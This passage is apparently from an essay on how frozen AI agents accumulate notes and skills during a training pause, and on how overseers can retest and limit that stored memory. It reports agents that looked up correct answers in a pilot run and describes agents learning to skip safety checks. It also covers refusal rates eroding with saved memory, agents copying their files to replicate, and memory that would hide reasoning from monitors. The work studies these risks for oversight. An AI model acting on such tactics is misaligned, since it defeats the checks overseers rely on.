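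Agents also improved very quickly in one pilot run by learning how to look up the correct answers. They discovered this during the early tasks, and by the third task they succeeded every time. Froger and colleagues excluded the run because its setup was faulty. The gain never appeared in fresh sessions, because each reset erased the discovery.

### When growth outpaces decay

Both growth curves can come out of a single formula if stored material loses its value over time. Suppose that agents add to their speed at a rate of g, as in the compounding model, but a share δ of everything they have gained so far is lost each day because notes go out of date, get lost in summaries or become hard to find:

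dS/dt = gS − δ(S − 1).

If δ is larger than g, speed levels off at δ/(δ − g). When δ is 2% a day, the store loses half its value every five weeks. With g at 1% a day, the ceiling is then 2, and the speeds match the levelling-off column in the earlier table. If better maintenance cuts δ to 0.5%, with the same model and the same rate of note-taking, speed reaches about 3.9 by day 180 and is still accelerating.

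The formula is too simple in several ways, and nobody has measured g or δ for a research laboratory. But it suggests that a plateau might not last. A system that has levelled off for two months could start to grow again after one good change to how it checks and retires its notes, and the agents might make that change themselves. Growth would still stop at any limit set by the model.

The formula also helps explain why the formal proofs went so well. A proved theorem stays valid, so δ was close to zero, apart from the difficulty of finding theorems again. Notes on fast-changing software, by contrast, may go out of date before they save as much time as they took to write.

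### The model as the limit

Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) notes that every note-taking agent has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next. Some models are much better at this than others. *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which different models played the video game Pokémon Red while keeping notes in files. Claude Sonnet 3.7 recorded battles, items and characters indiscriminately. After 10,000 steps it had won one of the game's badges and had 413 files, many of them out of date, which it spent much of its effort searching.

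Claude Fable 5 kept only plans, strategies and rules it had tested. It won four badges with nine files (ten in Lorica's account). Claude Opus 5.5 finished the game. In an earlier Anthropic comparison described by the blogger qingze, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had 31 files after 14,000 steps and was stuck in the second town, while Claude Opus 4.6 had ten files and three badges.

The newer model would probably play better than the older one even without notes, so the number of badges can't separate the effect of better notes from that of a better model. The files themselves are better evidence, since they show that the older model was poor at choosing what to save.

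杨 also reports that, on the database questions from *Continual Learning Bench*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote down guesses it hadn't checked. Claude Opus 5 was the first model to complete the whole loop, and its files contained verified rules, earlier answers and warnings about traps in the tasks. If this pattern is general, a hold on models would also limit the quality of their notes, and so how fast they accumulate useful material.

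The limit depends on a model's instructions as well as its weights. Lorica reports that more explicit instructions raised an older model's score from 0.364 to 0.641 in one of the experiments, much as they did in the puzzle experiments of Lenton and colleagues. But memory helped models less when Anthropic told them to record only their failures.

A separate review process can also correct some bad notes. During one Pokémon run, Claude wrote down the wrong location for a building and kept falling into the same trap because it trusted the note. Afterwards, a "dreaming" run compared the note with the original logs and corrected it, and Claude got through. The weights had not changed, so the model could already recognize the mistake, but not while it was relying on the note.

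These comparisons span several generations of models, which matters for a capability hold. A hold at the level of Sonnet 3.7 would probably have produced a huge number of useless files. The proposed holds would stop at systems at least as good as human experts, and those systems should be far better at deciding what to keep. Gains might therefore level off at a much higher point during a real hold than in most published experiments, though nobody knows how much higher.

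### The argument from human culture

People who expect large gains from frozen models sometimes appeal to human history. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Human brains have changed little in the last 50,000 years.
2. During that time, people accumulated an enormous amount of knowledge and technology.
3. What people can do increased enormously as well.
4. The accumulation caused most of that increase.
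5. Frozen models can accumulate knowledge in the same way.
6. Therefore systems of frozen models could also become enormously more capable.

The first three premises are not very controversial, at least if "changed little" refers to inborn abilities. The fourth has good support from research on cumulative culture, the process by which each generation inherits what earlier ones learned and adds to it. The psychologist Michael Tomasello compares this process to a ratchet, because people keep an improvement until someone finds a better one and so rarely slip back.

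Accumulation doesn't require much understanding. In *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*, Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) asked people to adjust the weights on a wheel so that it would roll down a track faster. People worked in chains, and each saw the settings the previous person had tried. The wheels got faster along the chain, but people's understanding of why did not improve. When people could also pass on their theories, the wheels improved no faster, and the theories narrowed what the next person tried. This is more encouraging for agents that save tested code than for agents that save explanations.

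Accumulated gains can be lost, however. Joseph Henrich (2004) argues in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* that Tasmanians lost a series of useful technologies, probably including bone tools and fishing spears, after rising seas cut them off from Australia. In his model, learners usually copy an expert imperfectly, and a small population produces too few lucky improvements to make up for the losses. Other researchers dispute both the model and its application to Tasmania. An AI laboratory can copy files perfectly, but it faces a similar problem whenever an agent summarizes or misunderstands a note.

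The fifth premise is the weakest, because humans learn by changing their brains. A physicist who has studied a textbook doesn't have to reread it before every calculation, and years of practice turn deliberate steps into quick judgements about what to try. The physicist's genes stay the same, but the connections in the brain change, and those connections are the closest thing a person has to weights. Frozen models can't learn this way, so a society of them is more like one in which everyone has Otto's memory trouble and an excellent notebook.

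That comparison somewhat understates what the models can do. They start with more knowledge from books than any person has, and they can learn a good deal within one session. They can also use a program without understanding how it works, just as most people use telephones. A society of Ottos with these abilities could achieve a lot. But when a task requires an agent to absorb a large body of new ideas, rather than look up a few, those ideas have to fit into the context window, and Froger and colleagues' results suggest that models use very long histories badly.

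History is also a poor guide to the speed of the process. The invented laboratory's 1,000 copies do about 490 agent-years of work in 180 days, which is a lot for a single project but very little compared with the work of all the people who have ever lived. The copies also lack the variety of a human population, in which people with different upbringings try different things, and a process that keeps the best ideas is limited by the ideas it can choose from.

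The argument refutes the claim that fixed inborn ability means fixed capability, but it doesn't show that frozen models could progress nearly as far as people did. Human culture has always depended on new brains growing up in it, because each generation of children absorbs what the last one discovered and can then take it for granted. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to train a new model on everything the old one had written, and a pause in training rules that out.

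## Learning in text compared with learning in weights

A pause in training stops a laboratory from building its agents' experience into their weights, but the agents can still write that experience down. If both kinds of learning make a system more capable, it seems odd for a pause to restrict only the first.

### The equivalence argument

Someone could object to a hold that covers only weights as follows:

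1. A capability hold aims to limit what AI systems can do.
2. Experience can change an agent's later behaviour through the text in its context window or through its weights.
3. Learning in text can raise a system's capability about as much as learning in weights.
4. A rule is arbitrary if it forbids one way of defeating its aim and ignores another that works about as well.
5. Therefore a hold that forbids learning in weights and ignores learning in text is arbitrary.

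The first premise fits Carlsmith's "sweet spot", whose boundaries depend on what AIs can do in their actual surroundings. But a hold may also aim to let people work for a long time with a system they have already tested and partly understand. That aim could justify treating learning in weights more strictly than learning in text, even if both brought equal gains.

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour et al., 2026) states the second premise in symbols, writing an agent's behaviour as π_θ(· | c), the probabilities of its possible outputs given its weights θ and its context c. Experience can therefore change the agent's behaviour through θ or through c. It can also do so through saved code, which supports the argument because a rule about weights doesn't cover code either.

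The fourth premise is reasonable if the two routes don't differ in other ways, such as how easily people can check them. The third is a factual claim that researchers have studied with mathematics and experiments.

### How a prompt can act like a change in weights

*Learning without training* (2025) proves that, in a simplified part of a language model, text in the context window has the same effect as a small update to the weights. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) extends the proof to the designs that current models use.

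The core of the proof is short. Inside the model, a layer multiplies a list of numbers by a table of weights, W. Call the list z if the context is missing and z_C if it is present. Now change the weights by

ΔW = W(z_C − z)zᵀ / ‖z‖².

Multiplying the changed weights by z gives Wz + W(z_C − z), which equals Wz_C. The changed layer therefore produces the same output without the context as the original layer does with it. For example, if W, z and z_C are the single numbers 3, 2 and 5, then ΔW is 4.5. The changed layer gives 7.5 × 2 = 15 without the context, and the original layer gives 3 × 5 = 15 with it.

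Goldwaser and colleagues show that changes like this, plus an adjustment to each layer's output, can reproduce the full effect of a context throughout a model. They tested the method on small versions of Google's Gemma 3, with a prompt that asked for a Martian weather forecast from a slightly annoyed robot. The altered model wrote the same forecast without seeing the prompt. The method is unstable at low numerical precision.

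This supports the equivalence argument less than it seems to. Each change fits only one token, and to compute the next one, the algorithm must first run the original model with the full context. This makes the method impractical for storing six months of experience. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) gets a single reusable change by averaging over many examples, but the result is only approximate.

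The proof shows that every context has a matching change in weights, but not that every useful change in weights has a matching text. Weights might be able to hold lessons that no prompt can convey.

### A direct test

Mirtaheri and colleagues compared learning in text with learning in weights using Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters. They gave it 109 tasks in four environments. It had to fix issues in one software package (22 tasks), manage files through simulated apps (21), measure temperatures and melting points in a text-based laboratory (22) and repair queries to a financial database (44).

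Only the agent's first 16 attempts at each new task counted towards its score. It then learned from them, made more unscored attempts, and went on to the next task. Any improvement in the score therefore had to come from earlier tasks, not from practice on the same one. The researchers ran the experiment with five different task orders.

The agent learned in text by keeping complete records of past attempts in its context window, up to about 76,000 tokens. The best of four versions kept at most one successful attempt per task and stopped adding records when it reached that limit.

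The researchers tried two ways of learning in weights. Reinforcement learning made the agent more likely to repeat what it had done in its better attempts. In self-distillation, a copy of the model was also given a successful attempt or the feedback on a failed one, and the agent was trained to bring its predictions closer to the copy's. Both methods trained a small adapter, a set of extra weights attached to the frozen model.

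| Kind of learning | Software | Apps | Laboratory | Database | Mean success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4% | 57.7% | 15.6% | 28.5% | 28.8% |
| Self-distillation only | 16.8% | 44.8% | 19.2% | 27.8% | 27.1% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 21.8% | 61.3% | 31.8% | 33.1% | 37.0% |
| Text only (best version) | 33.4% | 78.2% | 53.2% | 32.7% | 49.4% |
| Text and reinforcement learning | 37.6% | 74.5% | 58.1% | 36.3% | 51.6% |

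Learning in text alone added 20.6 percentage points and reinforcement learning alone added 8.2, while self-distillation made the agent slightly worse. Under a hold that banned weight updates but didn't cover text, the agent would still have made about 90% of the gain it made with both text and reinforcement learning. The remaining 2.2 points are uncertain because the two averages have standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3 points. But reinforcement learning raised the average for all four ways of keeping records, by as much as 6.3 points.

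The two kinds of learning also changed the agent's habits differently. With records of earlier work, the agent spent much less time looking up how the apps worked or where things were. But in the database environment, it increasingly submitted answers without first running a query. When reinforcement learning was added, the agent went back to running queries and kept the time savings in the other environments. A written reminder to test every answer might have had the same effect, but the experiment didn't include one.

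For one task order, the researchers tested the finished agents with parts removed. On software tasks it had already encountered, one agent succeeded 43.8% of the time with both its adapter and its records, 32.1% with the adapter alone and 23.6% with the records alone, so it had evidently stored experience in both.

They also moved records from one environment to another, which most memory experiments don't do. Records from each of the other three environments improved success on the software issues and reduced it on the app tasks. So accumulated state can help or hurt performance on work it wasn't written for.

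These results come from one small model and at most 44 closely related tasks per environment. Each weight-update method used only one training recipe, and the methods didn't have equal computing budgets. With a longer series of tasks, the records would no longer fit in the context window, which could favour learning in weights.

### Where weights may go further

Other experiments give some reason to expect such a shift. Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) say in *Learning, Fast and Slow* that better prompts usually can't match the gains from updating a model's weights. They estimate that their method, which combines the two, would eventually reach 25.0% on a set of hard fact-checking problems, compared with 17.3% for reinforcement learning alone. In the experiment by Mirtaheri and colleagues, reinforcement learning alone slightly beat text alone only in the environment with the most tasks,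 though that environment may have differed in other ways too.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods on a small model that learns to use tools, then to answer financial questions, then biology questions. One method that rewrites the prompt greatly improved the score on financial questions but lost nearly all of that improvement during the biology stage. Only a form of self-distillation finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels.

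*From a Prompt to Repertoires* (2026) explains how such forgetting can happen with frozen weights. The system tests a new prompt only on the current task and accepts it if results improve, so a rewrite can remove instructions that earlier tasks need. The invented laboratory's store should be less prone to this, because an agent can add a biology note without deleting a financial one.

Weight updates can do worse damage. Tiwari and colleagues trained a model on mathematics with reinforcement learning alone, then tried to teach it fact-checking. Its success rate fell to about zero within 40 training steps and stayed there.

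Learning in text may have a more fundamental limit when research creates whole new fields. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* quotes Steven Byrnes, who argues that an AI could not build one new field on top of another using only its context window. Models struggle with large amounts of interrelated material when nothing like it appeared in their training. Byrnes thinks that language models can't do this kind of learning at all, but that if they can, they will need weight updates to do it.

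The Fermat project is partial evidence against this view. Its agents built up about 30,000 linked theorems, far more than they could fit in their context at once. But they followed a published argument, so they didn't have to invent a new field of mathematics.

The third premise therefore seems right for tens or hundreds of related tasks, where learning in text may even work better than learning in weights, but it is much less certain for a decade of open-ended research. If Byrnes is right, banning weight-based learning would limit what such a programme could achieve, and the ban would not be arbitrary even if the programme kept accumulating text.

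### Moving experience between text and weights

Even if learning in text has a lower ceiling than learning in weights, a laboratory can later train what was learned in text into the weights. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with an image-generation model in *Internalizing Agent Experience into Diffusion Model Weights via On-Policy Context Distillation*. An agent accumulated skills for turning users' requests into better prompts, and the researchers then trained the image model to need less of this help.

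The training used two copies of the image model, a teacher and a student. The teacher received the user's request and the agent's improved prompt, while the student received only the request. At each step of making an image, training moved the student's prediction towards the teacher's. Afterwards, the model's average score when it worked directly from users' requests was 65.09, up from 60.52.

The team then emptied the skill library. Even without learned skills, the agent did slightly better on average with the updated image model than it had with the old model and a full library. Building a new library for the updated model added another 1.83 points. The process can therefore repeat, with new lessons stored as text and established ones trained into the weights. However, it only captures gains made through the prompt, not those from checking several images and choosing the best.

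Image models differ from research agents in many ways, but *MDSKILL* (2026) takes up the same idea for agents' skill memory. The notes stored during a hold are therefore also training material. On the day the hold ended, the invented laboratory could start training on 40,000 notes and the records behind them, so capability might jump even if it had barely risen during the hold.

Skills can also pass from a strong model to a weak one without training. In *Skill Transfer*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) took skill files that worked well for GPT-5.4 and adapted them for weaker models. GPT-5.4 and the weaker model attempted the same tasks, and an agent compared the steps they took. A second agent edited the skill file to spell out the steps the weaker model had skipped or done badly. The process ran for up to six rounds.

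In one spreadsheet task, the weak model stopped once the file recalculated without errors and never reopened it to check the cells it had changed. A strong model may check them without a reminder, so people who write skill files for strong models can easily leave that instruction out.

| Model, on spreadsheet tasks | No skill file | Original file | Adapted file |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 15.5% | 25.5% | 48.5% |
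| GPT-5.4-mini | 48.0% | 39.5% | 51.5% |

The weak models did worse with the original files than with no file in six of eight set-ups. This complicates the banking result, in which each model benefited from the other's notes, and suggests that a stolen or shared store may be much less useful to a model that didn't write it. Adapting the files offset this harm. It even helped GPT-5.4, whose success rate on the spreadsheet tasks rose from 67.5% to between 76.5% and 81.3%, so some of its failures also came from steps it performed unreliably.

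Lan and colleagues compare the method to distillation, which normally trains a small model to imitate a large one. The method requires a strong model and tasks that model can solve, and it can't do much about failures caused by a lack of ability. But under a hold that covers only weights, a laboratory could have a stronger model elsewhere write procedures for its own frozen one.

### Reading, deleting and bounding what a system learns

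The main argument for treating learning in text more leniently is that it is easier to control. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that the risks are much greater when people can't read what a system has learned and when the system can drift arbitrarily far from the version its developer tested. Both are more likely with weight updates, though they are matters of degree, and some weight updates may be interpretable.

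Suppose one of the laboratory's agents learns to skip a safety check because the check slows it down. If it writes this in a note, a reviewer can find the sentence, and an automatic filter can reject it before any other agent reads it. If the habit is in the weights instead, it is spread across a huge number of them, and the reviewer may notice it only when an agent skips a check.

Text also allows selective deletion. A laboratory can delete one note and keep the other 39,999, whereas undoing a weight update by restoring an old copy of the model also erases everything the model has learned since. A deleted lesson may still survive elsewhere, as the laboratory's rule about layer numbers did in a script after a clean-up had removed the rule itself.

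Learning in text may also limit drift, because the underlying model stays the same. In experiments by Tiwari and colleagues, when part of the learning took place in prompts, the model reached the same score with up to 70% less KL divergence (a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ) from its original version. However, they use KL divergence to track movement in the weights, and a system whose weights barely move could still behave very differently because of its prompts.

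Drift matters partly because an agent in use learns from whatever its job rewards, whereas a developer can choose training examples carefully. An agent whose job is to sell things, for example, may become more manipulative. This can happen through notes too, but a developer can more easily limit how far notes change the agent.

These advantages shrink as the store grows. If the laboratory's 40,000 notes average 200 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 500 hours to read them, not counting the skill files and code. AI reviewers could read them much faster, but notes that look harmless individually may still have a combined effect that no reviewer predicts.

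Text is more dangerous than weights in one respect, because it is easier to copy. The notes would take up only about 50 megabytes, and anyone with access to the same model could use them immediately. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes a scenario in which agents replicate by copying the files that define their personality and starting new agents with them, without needing to steal any weights.

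There are good reasons to be stricter about weights than about text, so the equivalence argument does not justify identical rules. But these are not reasons to ignore text altogether, since a note that everyone can read may still make the system more capable.

### The continual-learning overhang

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* takes up the concerns of Samuel Knoche, who asked whether AI already has an overhang in continual learning, meaning unused potential that a single missing technique could release. A language model's weights hold more facts than a person could learn in several lifetimes, and its context window can hold a long book, but nothing passes from the context window to the weights. If someone found a good way to connect them, models might improve quickly without another huge training run.

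This would also undermine safety methods that assume frozen weights. Developers currently test a model and then release that same model. If its weights keep changing in use, the test results apply to an earlier version.

At the time of Knoche's question, no leading model learned this way, but some small experimental ones did. Titans, a design from Google Research, has a memory module that updates its own weights as it reads, mostly when the input is unexpected. Hope, a later design from the same researchers, updates different parts of the network at different speeds. In one test, models learned two rare languages, one after the other. An ordinary model largely forgot the first language, while a version with Hope's slower-changing parts kept most of it. The largest Titans model had 760 million parameters and the largest Hope model had 1.3 billion.

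In their experiment, Mirtaheri and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to a 9-billion-parameter agent while it worked through its tasks, and this helped in 19 of 20 comparisons. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes a model that edits its own weights, including a test in which it tried to repair a damaged copy of itself. A hold that forbids only "training" might not cover such edits.

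*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* found little lasting improvement from a method that adjusts the weights to each input and then resets them. Overall, these results support a modest version of the overhang. Models can learn in their weights during use, but the published gains are fairly small, and learning in text did much better in the most direct comparison.

Cost is a practical obstacle to learning in weights. A company saves money by serving many customers at once with the same weights, and it loses this saving if every customer has a different version. A research laboratory would not have this problem, because its 1,000 copies work on one programme and could all share a single set of updated weights. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* also describes it as plausible that companies would keep agents with open-ended weight updates mostly for internal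 use. Weight-based learning might therefore become practical first in the kind of internal setting that a hold is meant to cover and that outsiders can see least.

### Technical borderline cases

The distinction between learning in text and learning in weights depends on which parameters count as weights. If learning in weights includes any learning that changes a network's weights or adds trained parameters, it covers most borderline cases, though these differ in how much of a model's behaviour they can affect.

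| Change | Form of learning | What it can affect |
|---|---|---|
| A small adapter trained on experience | Weights | Everything the model writes |
| New notes added to a search index | Text | Which notes the model can find |
| A retrained search network | Weights outside the main model | Which notes the model sees |
| Saved internal activity from a document | Text in another form | Outputs while it is loaded |
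| A trained numerical memory | Weights | Outputs while it is loaded |
| A retrained skill picker | Weights outside the main model | Which skill file the model gets |

**Small adapters.** The experiment by Mirtaheri and colleagues uses LoRA adapters, a common type. For a table of weights W, training leaves W unchanged and learns two thinner tables, A and B, so that the model uses W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and the thin tables have a width of 32, the adapter adds about 262,000 numbers to 16.8 million, or 1.6%. An inspector who compares only the original weights will find them unchanged, although the model behaves differently. The laboratory can remove an adapter as easily as a text file, but nobody can tell what an adapter has learned by reading it.

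Adding a new note's embedding to a search index changes no trained network, so it counts as learning in text. Retraining the network that produces the embeddings is learning in weights, even if the main model stays frozen. Retraining can help a lot when agents often fail to find the right note, but the notes are still readable, and a log can record which ones the agent received.

A system can save the internal numbers a model computes when it processes a document, so that the model doesn't have to process the document again. People can't read this memory, but anyone who has the document and the model can recompute it. As long as the laboratory keeps the document, the saved memory is just a more convenient form of the text.

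Other systems train the stored numbers. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* describes Cartridges, which keeps the main model frozen and trains a small component for each stage of learning. Its memories may correspond to a particular text, which would make them easier to interpret than ordinary weights, but training can also store information that isn't in the text. In the paper's tests, Cartridges made models more efficient but didn't help them much with new tasks. The worst case for oversight would be a memory that agents can write to and read without producing any words. An agent could then reason at length through its memory, and a monitor that reads its written reasoning would miss this.

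Retraining a router that picks skills, like the one in *Memento-Skills*, is weight-based learning, but its effect is very narrow. If the router picks one of the invented laboratory's 600 skill files, its choice gives the model at most about nine bits of information (log₂ 600 ≈ 9.2), while an adapter can influence every token. Rewriting a skill's description can provide some of the same benefit without training. Lan and colleagues' method did this when a weak model kept choosing the wrong skill.

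## Testing and limiting accumulated state during a hold

Agents change as they accumulate experience, whether they keep it in text or in weights, so the system tested on day 0 is not the one people will be using on day 180. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that testing only before release relies on the assumption that the system responds to a given question in the same way for every user and at all times. Safeguards often depend on the same assumption. For example, a monitor tuned on the day-0 system may miss kinds of misbehaviour that only appear later.

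*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Fazl Barez, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes an imaginary coding assistant that refuses to write attack software. Some users object that they are security professionals, and most of them are telling the truth, so the assistant gradually learns to refuse less often. Barez limits this concern to systems whose weights change.

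But Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, found a similar decline with frozen weights. Their coding agent worked on ordinary software problems for three rounds and saved strategies from its attempts. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this, but only 54.4% with the saved strategies in its context window. The baseline agent had no memory at all, so part of the drop may come from the longer prompt and not from what the agent had learned.

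### Sandboxes and forecasts

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing how a system changes as it learns. Before release, evaluators would let it work and learn over many sessions in a controlled sandbox. They could script its tasks, simulate users who react to it, or let it choose what to do next. At regular intervals, they would pause its learning and measure its abilities and habits, such as how often it refuses harmful requests. Many parallel runs would show how the system might develop.

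The sandbox records would also serve as training data for a monitor that forecasts the system's behaviour. Each record contains the system's state, the inputs it then received, and its measured behaviour some time later. After release, the monitor might estimate the chance that a particular ability will pass a threshold within a month. It should also report the uncertainty of its estimates and warn evaluators when the system is becoming harder to predict.

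Forecasts may fail if small differences grow quickly, as they do in weather. In a chaotic system, a difference d grows roughly as

d(t) = d(0) × e^(λt).

If differences between two copies of the laboratory's system doubled every ten days, they would grow about 260,000-fold in 180 days. Measuring the starting state twice as precisely would extend a useful forecast by only ten days. Nobody has shown that memory stores behave this way, but it is plausible. If the agent on day 4 had not written its note about layer numbers, other agents might have built different tools, which would have made different experiments easy.

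A system may also have several stable patterns it can settle into. For example, agents that often retrieve a certain note will do work influenced by it, and may then write more notes like it. Sandbox runs can reveal a bad pattern of this kind but can't rule one out. If 100 independent runs all end well, the true chance of a bad ending could still be as high as about 3%, and higher in circumstances the sandbox doesn't imitate.

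Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest designing systems that are easier to forecast. For example, a system could stop accumulating experience once forecasts become unreliable, or a "circuit-breaker" could pause its learning or undo some of it. They accept that this may be impossible for general-purpose systems, but argue that only experiments can settle this. *angles of attack for continual learning safety*, a post in the forum series "Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents", recommends work on their proposal but leaves open whether anyone can overcome the obstacles.

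Pacchiardi and colleagues argue against relying on existing output filters, which may miss new abilities or detect them too late. They also argue that testing everything after each step, as in traditional research on learning systems, is impossible for a general-purpose system that learns separately from every user. That is a good argument for a chatbot with a billion users, but it doesn't apply to a laboratory whose 1,000 copies share one store. The laboratory has only one learning path to follow, so an inspector can test the real system repeatedly and rely much less on forecasts.

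### Months of memory are hard to imitate

An earlier post in the series, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, points out that evaluators running tests before release can't easily imitate how real notes depend on each other, even if they fill a store with as many invented notes as the real one will contain. The post takes this point from Alex Mallen, who argues in Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* that evaluators can't simulate months of selection over which notes survive. In the laboratory, an agent wrote the conversion script because others had misused a rule, and a later library relied on the script. A model that wrote 40,000 plausible notes in an afternoon would not reproduce such a history.

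Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on how much the history matters in *Remembering More, Risking More*. They gave simulated office assistants for a medical practice and a university registrar about 4,000 ordinary messages each. After every 200 messages, they gave the assistant the same 40 test messages, without letting it save anything from the test. They counted a violation, such as revealing one patient's details to another, only if the assistant with memory committed it and an assistant without memory did not.

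Violations generally rose as memories accumulated. They reached about 30% to 50% of test messages with memory designs that searched the whole history, but stayed at about 10% to 20% with a design that kept only recent messages. Al-Tawaha and colleagues chose some of the test messages for having caused trouble in a pilot run, so rates in ordinary use would be lower. The rise mostly remained when they shuffled the earlier messages.

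The shuffling result suggests that an invented store might imitate a real one well if its contents are realistic. However, the assistants in this experiment did not influence which messages came next. In a laboratory, agents choose experiments partly based on earlier notes, and Mallen thinks evaluators can't reproduce this kind of history.

Testing the real store at intervals avoids the problem but takes a lot of resources, according to the forum series. Mallen gives the example of an auditing team that is already busy with the company's next model. During a hold there is no next model, so the team should have more time. The series expresses cautious optimism that tests without realistic memory will be enough for agents that do limited learning in text, but Shao and colleagues found a drop in refusals, which is a reason to doubt this.

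### A retesting protocol for the 180-day hold

In the hypothetical laboratory, an inspector could save a copy of the store and the harness every 30 days and test it on private tasks. The copy under test must be read-only, and the agents must never see the tasks or results afterwards. Otherwise, as Barez warns, the agents may learn to pass the tests.

Comparing scores over time is not enough, because the tasks may change too. Al-Tawaha and colleagues illustrate this with real emails from Enron. An email assistant with memory committed more violations as the messages became more sensitive, but so did one without memory. The inspector should therefore run four versions of the system on the same tasks at each check.

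| Version | Harness | Store | What a higher score than the original's suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Day 0 | Empty | (baseline) |
| Current | Current | Current | The system as a whole has improved |
| Wiped | Current | Empty | The harness or tools have improved |
| Swapped | Current | Unrelated notes of similar length | The extra text helps whatever its content |

The swapped version matters because irrelevant memories can change behaviour too. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models memories of a user's personality traits, such as impatience, and then tasks to which those traits were irrelevant. The models chose worse tool settings at rates of 38% to 83%, and at rates of 5% to 12% when the memories were neutral. With only an empty store for comparison, a researcher would have attributed both effects to the personality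 traits.

Frozen weights make this protocol easier because the inspector can rerun the original system on day 180. Every check can therefore use fresh tasks, and no task has to stay secret for six months. The inspector should always compare each copy with the day 0 system. If each copy were compared only with the previous one, six rises of 3 points would each look small but add up to 18.

The laboratory and the inspector should agree in advance on how large a rise triggers a review. In a review, the inspector would look for the notes that caused the rise. *DriftGuard* (2026) describes a method for estimating how much each retrieved memory contributed to a change in behaviour, on the grounds that a note's content is a poor guide to whether it caused the change.

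### How many tasks a five-point rise requires

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of tasks n that an evaluator needs to detect a difference δ between two systems that attempt the same tasks. In slightly simplified form, it is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × V / δ².

V is the variance of the difference between the two systems' scores on a task. z₁ and z₂ depend on the error rates the evaluator accepts. For a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, they are 1.96 and 0.84.

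According to Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, V is usually close to p(1 − p) if each system attempts each task once, where p is the success rate. At a success rate of 50%, V is 0.25, and detecting a 5-point rise takes

n = 7.85 × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 785 tasks.

If the two systems attempted different tasks, V would be 0.5 and each system would need about 1,570 tasks. Repeated attempts help because much of the variance is luck, as when a system solves a task once and fails it the next time. If luck accounts for 0.20 of the 0.25, four attempts per task reduce V to 0.05 + 0.20/4 = 0.10, and 314 tasks are enough. The total number of attempts across both systems rises from 1,570 to about 2,500, which is worthwhile if computing is cheaper than writing tasks.

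If the inspector uses 800 tasks with one attempt each, the standard error is about 1.8 points. Ordering a review whenever the measured rise reaches 3.5 points would catch a true rise of 5 points about 80% of the time, compared with half the time for a 5-point trigger. If nothing had changed, the 3.5-point trigger would cause a false alarm about 2.4% of the time in a single check, and about 14% of the time in at least one of six checks.

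*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, can correct for such repeated comparisons, but the correction makes real rises harder to detect. During a hold it may be better to accept some false alarms, since a review can start by running more tasks.

Related tasks provide less information than independent ones. If 800 tasks come from 20 software projects, a system that learns one project well may improve on all 40 of that project's tasks. Miller found that accounting for such groups made the standard error about three times as large on one reading test. The inspector would then need about nine times as many tasks for the same precision.

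Six checks of four versions on 800 tasks require 19,200 attempts. At two hours each, they would take 1,600 days of one copy's time, or less than 1% of the laboratory's labour. If each attempt took a full day, the share would be almost 11%. Writing 4,800 private tasks, 800 for each check, may be harder than running them, especially if they must resemble real research. Many agent benchmarks are far smaller, and with 100 tasks the inspector could reliably detect only a rise of about 14 points or more.

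### Limits on the store and what they cost

A laboratory could also restrict what its agents keep.

| Limit | What it stops | Cost to alignment work |
|---|---|---|
| Wiping the store every 30 days | Gains that take more than a month to build | Agents have to repeat work after each wipe |
| A read-only store | New notes and skills | Agents can't build on their own experience |
| A separate store for each project | The spread of methods and errors between projects | Each project repeats the others' discoveries |
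| Expiry dates | Reliance on old notes | Rarely needed warnings disappear |
| Human approval of new skills | Skills that reviewers recognize as dangerous | Reviewers' time and some delay |
| A ban on general-purpose tools | Tools that would also speed up capability research | Slower experiments |

Wiping works whether or not gains compound. With a wipe every 30 days, the work each copy does falls from 505 days' worth to 210 in the first growth model described earlier, and from 277 to 205 in the second. The laboratory therefore doesn't have to know which model is right, but in either case it loses most of the benefit of memory. It would also have to keep the research results, which are the purpose of the hold, and agents could recover many of their old methods by reading those results.

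A read-only store is an even stricter limit. In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, Seth Herd compares an agent that can't form new memories to an office worker with severe amnesia. The worker can follow written instructions, but even data entry goes better when people learn to recognize common errors. A researcher's work would presumably suffer more. The limit is also incomplete if agents can still edit shared code, since, as Mallen notes, codebases and workplace chats can serve as memory too.

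Giving each research problem a separate store seems less disruptive. Agents working on deception could still learn from each other, though not from those working on sycophancy. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues on automated alignment research, agents seemed to do worse without their shared forum. But those agents all worked on one problem, so sharing between different problems might help less.

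Expiry dates hardly limit capability if agents can renew useful notes. They might still improve safety by making a store more like the recent-messages memory that kept violations low in the office experiment. A laboratory can get a similar effect without deleting anything by limiting how far back agents search. It would still have to monitor how agents summarize, because a summary can contain claims nobody made. In one case described by Al-Tawaha and colleagues, a system summarized two employees' severance payments as a range of £15,000 to £25,000, and the assistant then promised a third employee £20,000.

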